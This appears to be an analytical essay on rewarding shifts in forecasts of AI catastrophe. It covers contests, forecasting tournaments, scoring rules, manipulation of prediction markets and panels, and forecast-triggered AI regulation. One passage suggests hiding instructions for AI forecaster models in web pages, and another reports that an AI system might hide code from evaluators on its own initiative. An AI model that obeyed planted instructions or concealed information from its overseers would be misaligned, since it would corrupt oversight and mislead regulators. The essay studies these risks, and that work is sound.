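The contest drew 135 entries (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). One of the two first prizes went to an essay arguing from interest rates that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. The other went to an essay arguing that human evolution is no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI's abilities without a matching improvement in its alignment. Other winners included "Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default" and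 "Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe".

A reader asked whether Open Philanthropy was now less worried about AI. Schukraft replied that the winning entries had not collectively changed even the judges' views "a ton". The contest was meant to find the best challenges to the organisation's position, so he was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical than the judges. The judges had also liked some entries because they argued clearly for conclusions that the judges rejected.

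In practice, the contest rewarded clear and serious challenges. Open Philanthropy had promised six prizes to the best entries, so it would have spent the same $225,000 whether the judges changed their estimates by 20 percentage points or not at all. That may well be a good use of the money, since a strong objection can be worth having even if the reader rejects it. But the prizes don't measure how much the essays changed the judges' forecasts, let alone how much they changed the risk.

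The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal of the interest-rate essay and was puzzled that the essay won. He regretted not entering his rebuttal, which he hadn't thought to do. Rebuttals complicate any scheme that pays for changes in estimates. Suppose an essay lowers a judge's estimate from 15% to 7% and a rebuttal brings it back to 15%. A funder who compares only the first and last estimates will pay neither author, while one who pays per bit will pay both in full.

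Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 award, more than either first prize, for the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It called them the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. They forecast short-run events and disasters as late as 2100. Over four stages, they worked in teams, revised their forecasts and wrote down their reasons.

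Hadshar explains that the organisers wanted to reward arguments that made other people more accurate. They relied on reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030, and they also paid bonuses to participants who both wrote persuasive explanations and predicted the others' forecasts well.

The median forecasts for 2100 were far apart. The last row of the table comes from a survey that 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts answered after the tournament.

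| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |
| Humanity goes extinct, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

The last row uses nearly the same definition of AGI as the Future Fund's prize. Beckstead's 15% also covered outcomes short of extinction, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the median expert was already below his 7% threshold, and the median superforecaster was below 3%. Beckstead could have moved his estimate far enough to trigger a prize just by deferring to these people. He had said he might be persuaded if a group of technical experts reached very different conclusions and explained them.

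These forecasts also suggest a problem with the Fund's jury. A superforecaster who starts at 1% cannot lower her estimate by 8 points, however good the argument for safety. If the jurors had looked for entries that moved their own forecasts, as the Fund suggested they might, they would mostly have noticed arguments that the risk was high. They could have avoided this by asking what ought to persuade somebody who starts at 15%, but that is harder.

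Although participants were offered money for persuading each other, neither side changed the other's estimates much in four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say that this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They support this by reporting that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

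Some participants gave more mundane reasons in comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. They had argued in writing with people they knew mostly by username, and one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting his own reasoning in the meantime. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The format may therefore be partly to blame. But the smaller project of 2023 added video calls, and its two groups still ended nearly as far apart as they began.

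A question's wording can affect estimates far more than arguments do. A commenter on the same announcement pointed to a survey of the public in which asking for the odds of extinction (one in so many) instead of a percentage lowered estimates by six orders of magnitude. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities. Still, anyone who pays for changes in estimates should fix the question's wording and the answer format before the contest starts.

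The payments for predicting other people's forecasts tended to favour sceptics. The fifth of superforecasters who did best at this gave a median chance of 1.82% for an AI catastrophe by 2100. The top fifth of experts gave a median of 3%, a quarter of the figure for all experts. This could mean that the better forecasters saw less danger, but the top fifth of experts was only five people, and the superforecasters owed their advantage to predicting one another. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

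Some of the short-run questions have since been resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Across four measures, superforecasters had given what happened an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. But across all the resolved questions, accuracy was almost uncorrelated with views on long-run risk. A funder who paid people for short-run accuracy would therefore not have learned whose forecast of catastrophe to trust.

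### Paying for accuracy instead of movement

A logarithmic market scoring rule, which Robin Hanson devised, pays people for moving a forecast only if the move turns out to improve it. The organiser posts a starting forecast and anyone may replace it. At resolution, each person receives the logarithmic score of the forecast they entered minus the score of the one they replaced. If someone changes the forecast from *q* to *q′*, the payment is

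$$\ln\frac{q'}{q}\ \text{ if the event happens,}\qquad \ln\frac{1-q'}{1-q}\ \text{ if it does not.}$$

For example, a person who moves a forecast of catastrophe from 10% to 5% gains ln(0.95/0.90) = 0.054 if there is no catastrophe and loses ln 2 = 0.693 if there is one. If the organiser pays $1 million per unit, that is a gain of $54,000 or a loss of $693,000. Whether the move is worth making depends on the true risk. If it is 5%, the expected payment is

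$$0.95 \times 0.054 - 0.05 \times 0.693 = +0.017,$$

or about $17,000. If it is 10%, the expected payment is

$$0.90 \times 0.054 - 0.10 \times 0.693 = -0.021,$$

a loss of about $21,000. The break-even point is a true risk of about 7.2%, and the expected payment is highest for someone who enters exactly the true risk.

For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the tournament's superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and its experts 8.6%. Under the scoring rule, an expert who raised the forecast from 2.3% to 8.6% would have gained 1.32 units, or $1.32 million at the same scale, without having to persuade any superforecasters. If the event had not happened, the expert would have lost about $67,000.

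The rule also handles rebuttals sensibly. If one person moves the forecast from 10% to 5% and another moves it back to 10%, one gains exactly what the other loses, so the organiser pays nothing overall.

The next table compares three people who each move a forecast from 10% to 5%. A prize based on the size of the change would pay them all the same amount.

| How the forecast fell | True risk | Expected payment under the scoring rule | Risk removed |
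|---|---|---|---|
| A bad argument persuaded people | 10% throughout | −0.021 | None |
| A researcher discovered that the risk was lower than people thought | 5% throughout | +0.017 | None |
| An engineer made AI safer | Fell from 10% to 5% | +0.017 | 5 points |

Paying for accuracy removes the reward for the bad argument, which is an advantage over the Worldview Prize. But the researcher and the engineer have the same expected payment, because the score depends only on the forecast and the outcome. A catastrophe is equally likely whether the risk was always 5% or someone reduced it to 5%. This is fine for a funder who wants accurate beliefs, but one who wants to reward safety work would still need separate evidence of what the engineer changed.

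The money also goes to whoever enters the new forecast, who may not be the person who did the work. If the engineer publishes her results before she bets, a faster trader can take the whole payment. (Traders may also bluff, as Di, Dimitrov and He (2019) point out, by hiding what they believe in order to profit from a later correction.)

Small projects would earn almost nothing because the payment, like the incentive under the Brier score, shrinks with the square of the change. For a small change *δ* to a forecast *p*, the expected payment to someone who is right is about

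$$\frac{\delta^{2}}{2p(1-p)}.$$

A grant that lowers the risk from 6% to 5.9% would earn its team about $9 at $1 million per unit. Starting from 10%, cutting the risk by half a point would earn less than a hundredth as much as cutting it by 5 points, even though it would save a tenth as many lives. Cotton-Barratt argued that the value of information follows the same pattern, but the value of making AI safer doesn't.

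Large stakes would be hard for most entrants to afford. To match the Future Fund's $500,000 prize for moving a forecast from 15% to 7%, an organiser would have to pay about $5.6 million per unit of log score. The entrant would then receive $500,000 if no catastrophe happened, but would have to put up about $4.2 million to cover the loss if one did. A sponsor could lend essay writers the stake, but a writer who didn't have to repay it could bet on a bad argument without risking their own money.

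Under this rule, the organiser also pays nobody until the question resolves. The person who moved the forecast from 10% to 5% must deposit $693,000 with the organiser and can earn at most $54,000, a return of 7.8%, or about 0.3% a year on a question about 2050. The organiser could pay interest on the deposit, but no deposit would deter a careless bet against extinction, because the bettor would lose it only if everyone were dead.

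An organiser could avoid the wait by settling the bets in 2030 against a panel's forecast that year. If the panel said 5%, the payment would be the average of the payments for the two possible outcomes, weighted 5% and 95%, which is 0.017. But the person with the bad argument would also receive 0.017 if the panel still believed that argument in 2030.

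## What people would do if rewarded for moving forecasts

Suppose a foundation pays $1 million for every basis point by which a panel's forecast of AI catastrophe falls in a year. This is a hundredth of $100 million, the low end of one estimate NunoSempere collected. A research team can earn the money by making AI safer, or by influencing what the panel reads, who sits on it or when it answers. If $100,000 of engineering lowers the forecast by 0.1 basis points, the team only breaks even. It would earn ten times what it spent if $100,000 of public relations lowered the forecast by one basis point.

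Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value once people aim at it, applies to rewarding people for lowering forecasts. As long as nobody gains from a low forecast, the forecast is probably somewhat related to the risk, because forecasters look at things that affect the risk, such as laws and safety tests. Rewarding low forecasts gives people a reason to change what forecasters see without changing the risk.

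Some Bitcoin traders appear to have moved the price to win bets in 2026. In February, Polymarket, a large prediction market, launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin rises over a five-minute period and nothing if it falls. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found that net orders on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, then jumped by about half in the last ten seconds of each period. The price partly reversed within another ten seconds, which suggests that traders were pushing it past its starting price to win their bets. In the periods that the paper classes as manipulated, a side with a 90–100% chance of winning lost 34% of the time when a late push went against it, compared with 1% in normal periods. In two months, 821 accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods. Dai and colleagues identify these traders by their profits,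 so they have no direct evidence of intent.

### Ways to raise the score

A team could lobby the panel's members with briefings, dinners and flattering summaries of its work. It may not need to persuade many of them. In a panel of eleven whose middle three forecasts are 5%, 6% and 7%, the median is 6%. If the person at 6% drops to 5%, so does the median, and the team earns $100 million even though AI is no safer. If governments rely on the panel, they may then take fewer precautions.

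If the foundation measures the forecast on known dates, a team can time its publications around them. It would publish anything frightening just before the first measurement, so that the forecast starts high, and hold reassuring results until just before the last. Delaying useful results does harm, because others can't use a method for catching dangerous models until the team publishes it.

Holding back alarming results altogether is worse. A warning can raise the forecast even when it lowers the risk. In the earlier example of an unexpected evaluation, an evaluator who hid the bad news would avoid a 1-point rise in the forecast, but developers would take no precautions, and the risk would be 8 points higher than if they had been warned.

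Before doing any work, a team that helps set up the measurement can improve its score by influencing whose forecasts count and how the question is worded. In the 2023 project on AI risk, a programme that cut the risk by a tenth would have earned about 170 times as much credit from the concerned group as from the sceptics. LEAP's experts thought a much smaller AI disaster was about thirty times as likely by 2050 as one that kills a tenth of humanity, so a team that prevents small accidents would want the foundation to ask about those. These choices don't affect the risk directly, but they steer money towards people who are good at negotiating definitions.

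If the forecast is a market price, a team can move it by trading. To lower the price of an extinction contract, the team buys shares that pay $1 if there is no extinction. When the price implies a 3% risk, each share costs about 97 cents. The team gets $1 per share if humanity survives, and if it doesn't, nobody is alive to be affected by the loss. So whatever the actual risk, the main cost of lowering the price is having money tied up for decades. The trades don't change the risk, but they mislead anyone who relies on the price.

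Panels of AI models may be cheaper to influence than panels of people. The models on the AIRO dashboard choose their own web searches every week, so a team could publish pages that answer the exact question the models are researching with reassuring statistics. One page might reach all four models, whereas a lobbyist has to win over human experts one by one. The team could also test drafts on the same commercial models and keep the one that lowers the forecast most. At $8 a forecast, testing a hundred drafts would cost $800. Some people might go further and hide instructions to the models in a page's text. None of this reduces the risk, and it makes the web less useful to everyone else trying to estimate it.

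### How far a careful panel can protect itself

Forecasters who know about these tricks can allow for them, but a clever sender can sometimes still move their forecasts. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run but must report the result truthfully.

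A perfect investigation would lead to convictions 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with a lax one that incriminates all of the guilty and three-sevenths of the innocent. The share of defendants it incriminates is

$$0.3 + 0.7\times\tfrac{3}{7} = 0.6.$$

The judge convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and understands exactly why the prosecutor chose this investigation. Half of the people she convicts are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict them.

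The prosecutor changes her decisions because she acts only when her belief crosses a threshold, but her average belief stays at 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. Similarly, a team can't expect to lower a rational panel's average forecast by choosing which tests to run, if the panel shares the team's starting beliefs and knows what the team did. So if the foundation pays in proportion to the fall in the forecast, the team gains nothing on average from a misleading test.

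A bonus for reaching a threshold, however, can reward a laxer test. Suppose again that the world is equally likely to be hard, with a 20% risk, or easy, with a 2% risk, and that the foundation pays the bonus if the forecast falls from 11% to 8% or less. With a perfect test, the foundation pays half of the time. With a laxer test, which the AI passes in every easy world and half of the hard ones, it pays three-quarters of the time, because a pass lowers the forecast to exactly 8%. The panel has made no mistake, but in half of the hard worlds developers miss a warning that a better test would have given them.

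A team can lower the average forecast by publishing selectively if the panel doesn't allow for this. Suppose the team runs a perfect test and publishes the result only if it is reassuring. In easy worlds the forecast falls to 2%. In hard worlds the panel hears nothing and stays at 11%. The average is then 6.5%, which is 4.5 points lower, although the risk hasn't changed. A panel that knew about the test would take silence to mean a bad result and raise its forecast to 20%, which would bring the average back to 11%.

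But the panel may not know whether anyone ran a test. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that nobody did, silence raises its forecast only to 14%. A team that always runs the test can exploit this doubt, because the panel's forecast will then average 8%.

Real audiences probably don't allow for this enough. In one of Kamenica and Gentzkow's applications, a lobbyist pays for research to influence a rational politician, and does best by funding either a fully revealing study or none. Yet industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the intended audience may not be fully rational, or that lobbyists distort the results afterwards. The lobbyists' aims may also differ from those in the model.

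A rational panel may still be open to persuasion if the team starts from different beliefs. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows that, under fairly general conditions, a sender can benefit from persuasion for almost any pair of differing starting beliefs. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* proves a related result, that each side expects new information to bring the other's belief closer to its own on average. For example, a developer who is 90% sure that the world is easy expects a perfect test to lower the panel's forecast from 11% to 3.8%. A researcher who is 90% sure that it is hard expects the same test to raise the forecast to 18.2%. Payment by forecast would therefore encourage optimists to run honest tests, which is useful, but discourage the most worried people, who may know best where to look.

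### Attacks on prediction markets

Economists have studied manipulation most closely in prediction markets, where they can see the trades and the prices. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, concluded that known attempts at manipulation had little effect except briefly, because other traders profit by correcting a false price. They added that the effect of an attempt depends partly on how thinly traded the market is.

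Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, examined more than a century of election markets and ran one experiment of their own. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran much larger experiments on Manifold, a site where anyone can create a market. They chose at random whether to push each price up or down, and in the first experiment they left a third group of markets alone. The table lists Rhode and Strumpf's four cases first.

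| Market | Attack | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|
| New York election betting, 1880–1944 | Large bets associated with political parties | Days |
| Iowa Electronic Market, 2000 | Random trades worth about 2% of total volume | A few hours |
| TradeSports, 13 September 2004 | George W. Bush's price fell 13 points | About 45 minutes |
| TradeSports, 15 October 2004 | George W. Bush's price fell 44 points | About 3 minutes |
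| 817 Manifold markets, 2023–24 | Pushes of 5 points up or down | More than half remained after 60 days |
| 110 Manifold markets convertible to cash, 2024–25 | Pushes of 4 points up or down | Still visible after 6 days |

In the larger Manifold experiment, the pushes opened a 10-point gap between the two groups of markets. The gap shrank to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. Markets with more traders recovered faster. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, where traders could look up an independent forecast, undid 47% of the push within a week, compared with 23% for the others, although this difference could be due to chance.

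Rasooly and Rozzi attacked only markets that would cost about $2 or less to move by 5 percentage points. Small probabilities cost more to move. Under the basic pricing formula for these markets, pushing a price from 6% to 1% costs about 57 times as much as pushing it from 50% to 45%, or about $115 in a market where the cheaper push costs $2. At $1 million per basis point, the foundation would owe $500 million for the drop from 6% to 1%.

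Large markets cost far more to move. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, matched 173.7 million trades with news articles. They estimate that it costs $0.7–1.0 million to move a price by 5 points and have a news outlet cite the result. The estimate is similar for obscure and prominent markets, because obscure markets are cheaper to move but journalists cite them less. It is calculated from ordinary trading and doesn't show that anyone manipulated a price. Some traders can afford much more. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) mentions a French trader who bet $45 million on Donald Trump in 2024, which temporarily raised Trump's odds.

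An attack can succeed even if the price recovers immediately. The trader behind the October 2004 attack invested about $20,000, and newspapers across the country reported the price drop. A full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* would have cost $200,000.

Laboratory experiments on manipulating prediction markets have had mixed results. In several early ones, other traders allowed for the manipulators and prices stayed informative. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, note that those manipulators bore their own trading losses. In their own experiment, eight traders received imperfect clues about whether an asset was worth 0 or 100, while forecasters watched the market and invested based on their conclusions. Some manipulators knew the answer, had plenty of money and were paid more the more the forecasters got wrong. They made the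 market useless as a guide, although traders' unfilled offers remained informative. Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each version. Still, a company that needs a low forecast to keep operating would be more like these manipulators than like an ordinary trader seeking a profit.

### Markets that never pay out

Most of this evidence comes from markets that resolve within weeks or months. An election market recovers from manipulation because traders who bet against a false price will soon collect their winnings. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a model in which manipulators improve prices, because their mistaken trades make it more profitable for others to become informed. This argument fails for extinction markets, because nobody could collect the winnings from correcting a price that is too low. Kendiukhov's forum post *AI Doom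 Markets* lists such markets, and one reader of the post concludes that they work as polls weighted by how much play money each person has.

Catastrophe markets also lack the independent information that helps prices recover from manipulation, since people estimating the chance of catastrophe by 2050 have little to go on besides the price. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, a manipulated price takes longer to recover when traders treat the price itself as evidence, and it never recovers if they rely on it entirely. Rasooly and Rozzi left markets with very distant deadlines out of their experiment because few other platforms run them, but they acknowledge that such markets may be relatively easy to manipulate.

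Prediction markets can misprice unlikely events even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. In July 2003, traders on TradeSports were offering to buy at 5% and sell at 8% a bet that the S&P 500 share index would end the year below 600. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated from the much larger options market that the chance was about 1%. An error of several percentage points would be larger than most catastrophe forecasts.

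So the quick recoveries in election markets are weak evidence of how a catastrophe market would behave. The Manifold results are a better guide, though a catastrophe market would probably do worse. They are also somewhat relevant to panels, because forecasters who can see the last published median may treat it as evidence, as the traders did with the price.

Markets that compare outcomes with and without a decision can also be manipulated because, as *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* explains, the organisers cancel all bets on the option nobody chooses. An opponent of a safety law could bet heavily that catastrophe is likely if the law passes. If legislators reject the law because of the resulting price, the opponent gets the money back.

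### Forecasts as a trigger for regulation

The economist Jason Abaluck has proposed giving automated forecasts of disaster legal force, which would give AI developers a strong interest in keeping them low. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that a government agency or outside body build a set of AI forecasters, called evaluators, that can read the code, training runs and research notes of every leading developer. Each evaluator would forecast specific disasters over periods of one to twelve months, assuming that the developer's plans go ahead. If the probability passed a set level, the developer would have to pause. It could resume once the probability of disaster, forecast on the assumption that it resumes, had stayed low enough for a fixed time.

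Abaluck doesn't settle on a level for the trigger. He thinks a more than 10% risk of extinction within a year would clearly demand immediate action, but that even much lower risks could justify a shutdown. His example of a well-specified forecast is the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029 if OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7, by June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards.

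Abaluck expects developers to respond by becoming more careful, which is the purpose of the law, or by hiding information. For deliberate concealment that seriously impairs oversight, he proposes large civil penalties, loss of permission to train or release models, and criminal liability. Audits would check that the evaluators had received everything. An AI system might also hide code from the evaluators on its own initiative. He doubts that anyone can prevent this completely, so he wants evaluators to allow for it in their forecasts and regulators to tighten control over any system caught doing it.

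The proposal handles some of the tricks well. Its evaluators read a company's code, so a press release is less likely to mislead them. They run in secure environments without outbound internet access. Abaluck would also use models from several sources and keep developers from knowing which ones, to make collusion harder.

But a legal trigger is a threshold, and the prosecutor's strategy worked because of a threshold. Penalties for concealment apply only to information that exists. A developer whose forecast is 9% can decline to run an experiment that might raise it past the threshold to 11%, or run a lax version, and then hand over complete and truthful records. Evaluators with read-only access can't run the missing experiment, so the regulator would need to choose at least some of the tests. It should also expect employees to start writing their research notes with the evaluators in mind.

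Abaluck says that counterfactual forecasts, which estimate how much each possible regulation would change the risk, would be more useful for decisions than forecasts that assume current plans continue. He thinks they would be harder to make because the answers depend heavily on the details of the regulation. A regulator would therefore learn from his trigger that something needs to be done, but not what. For a funder who wants to know what a particular project achieved, estimating the effects of specific actions is the harder and more important part of the problem.

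### Safeguards and their costs

A foundation can make lobbying harder by keeping its panel secret or drawing a new one each time. If it picks ten people from a pool of 200, a team that wants to reach five of them has to lobby about 100 people. Secrecy also makes it harder to tailor web pages to a particular AI model, though a team can test its drafts on all the leading ones. Secrecy doesn't help when a team withholds results, because every possible panel sees the same incomplete record.

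Secrecy prevents outsiders from questioning the forecasters, and rotation adds noise. If individual forecasts in the pool have a standard deviation of 5 points, the averages of two separately drawn panels of ten will typically differ by about 2.2 points, which is worth $220 million under the foundation's scheme. The foundation can avoid this noise by asking one panel for forecasts with and without the project, but the doubts about hypothetical questions apply to those forecasts.

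Measuring late or averaging many readings reduces what people can gain by timing their actions. In August 2026 Polymarket began to settle its five-minute contract on Bitcoin's average price over the last 60 seconds, so pushing the price for ten seconds moved the settlement price only a sixth as much. A group of accounts that had made $7.4 million in the manipulated periods of the 79 days before the change made about $8,000 in the next 79. Similarly, an announcement that lowers a forecast by 0.3 points for two weeks lowers the average of a year's weekly readings by only about 0.01 points.

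Measuring late works less well against distortions that last, and more than half of the Manifold pushes lasted two months. It also lets in more unrelated news. A forecast that drifts by 0.2 points in a typical week will drift by about 1.4 points in a year, far more than most projects could change it. The shortest window lets in the least noise but is also the easiest to game.

Forecasts of intermediate events offer better protection against lobbying, misleading web pages and false prices, because they can eventually be checked against what happened. Abaluck would test his evaluators on events such as security incidents and the benchmark results of unreleased models. But people can also manipulate how a question resolves, as traders did with the Bitcoin contract that resolved every five minutes. Developers could do the same to a question about security incidents if it relied on their own reports,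 so someone independent has to decide what happened. A funder also has to accept that preventing these events may do little to prevent a catastrophe, just as uptake of safety work may do little to reduce risk.

Preregistration is the best remedy for selective publication. Leading medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone. A safety team could likewise register its test, the wording of the forecasting question and the measurement date. The panel could then treat a missing result as bad news. Registration would also stop the team from changing the question later.

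Requiring teams to register tests in advance wouldn't stop them from choosing lax ones. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example discloses everything and still sways the judge by choosing which investigation to run. A funder should therefore let the forecasting panel see the test's design and avoid paying bonuses for reaching a threshold. People also can't register a danger they discover by accident, and some of the most important warnings may come that way. It would be safer to pay evaluators a fixed fee for good tests, regardless of the results or their effect on the forecast.

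The foundation could go further and use the forecast only to inform its judgment, with no payment formula for anyone. This weakens all of these incentives, because a team can no longer calculate what a lower forecast is worth, but grantees will still try to influence any number they know a funder reads. The foundation also gives up a rule that outsiders could check and goes back to relying partly on the intuition that the score was supposed to replace.

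*Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports experiments in which managers used market prices to make decisions. Managers who suspected manipulation relied too little on the prices and chose worse policies, even when there was none. Paying people to move a forecast gives everyone good reason to suspect manipulation, so a forecast may influence funders more when nobody earns money by moving it.
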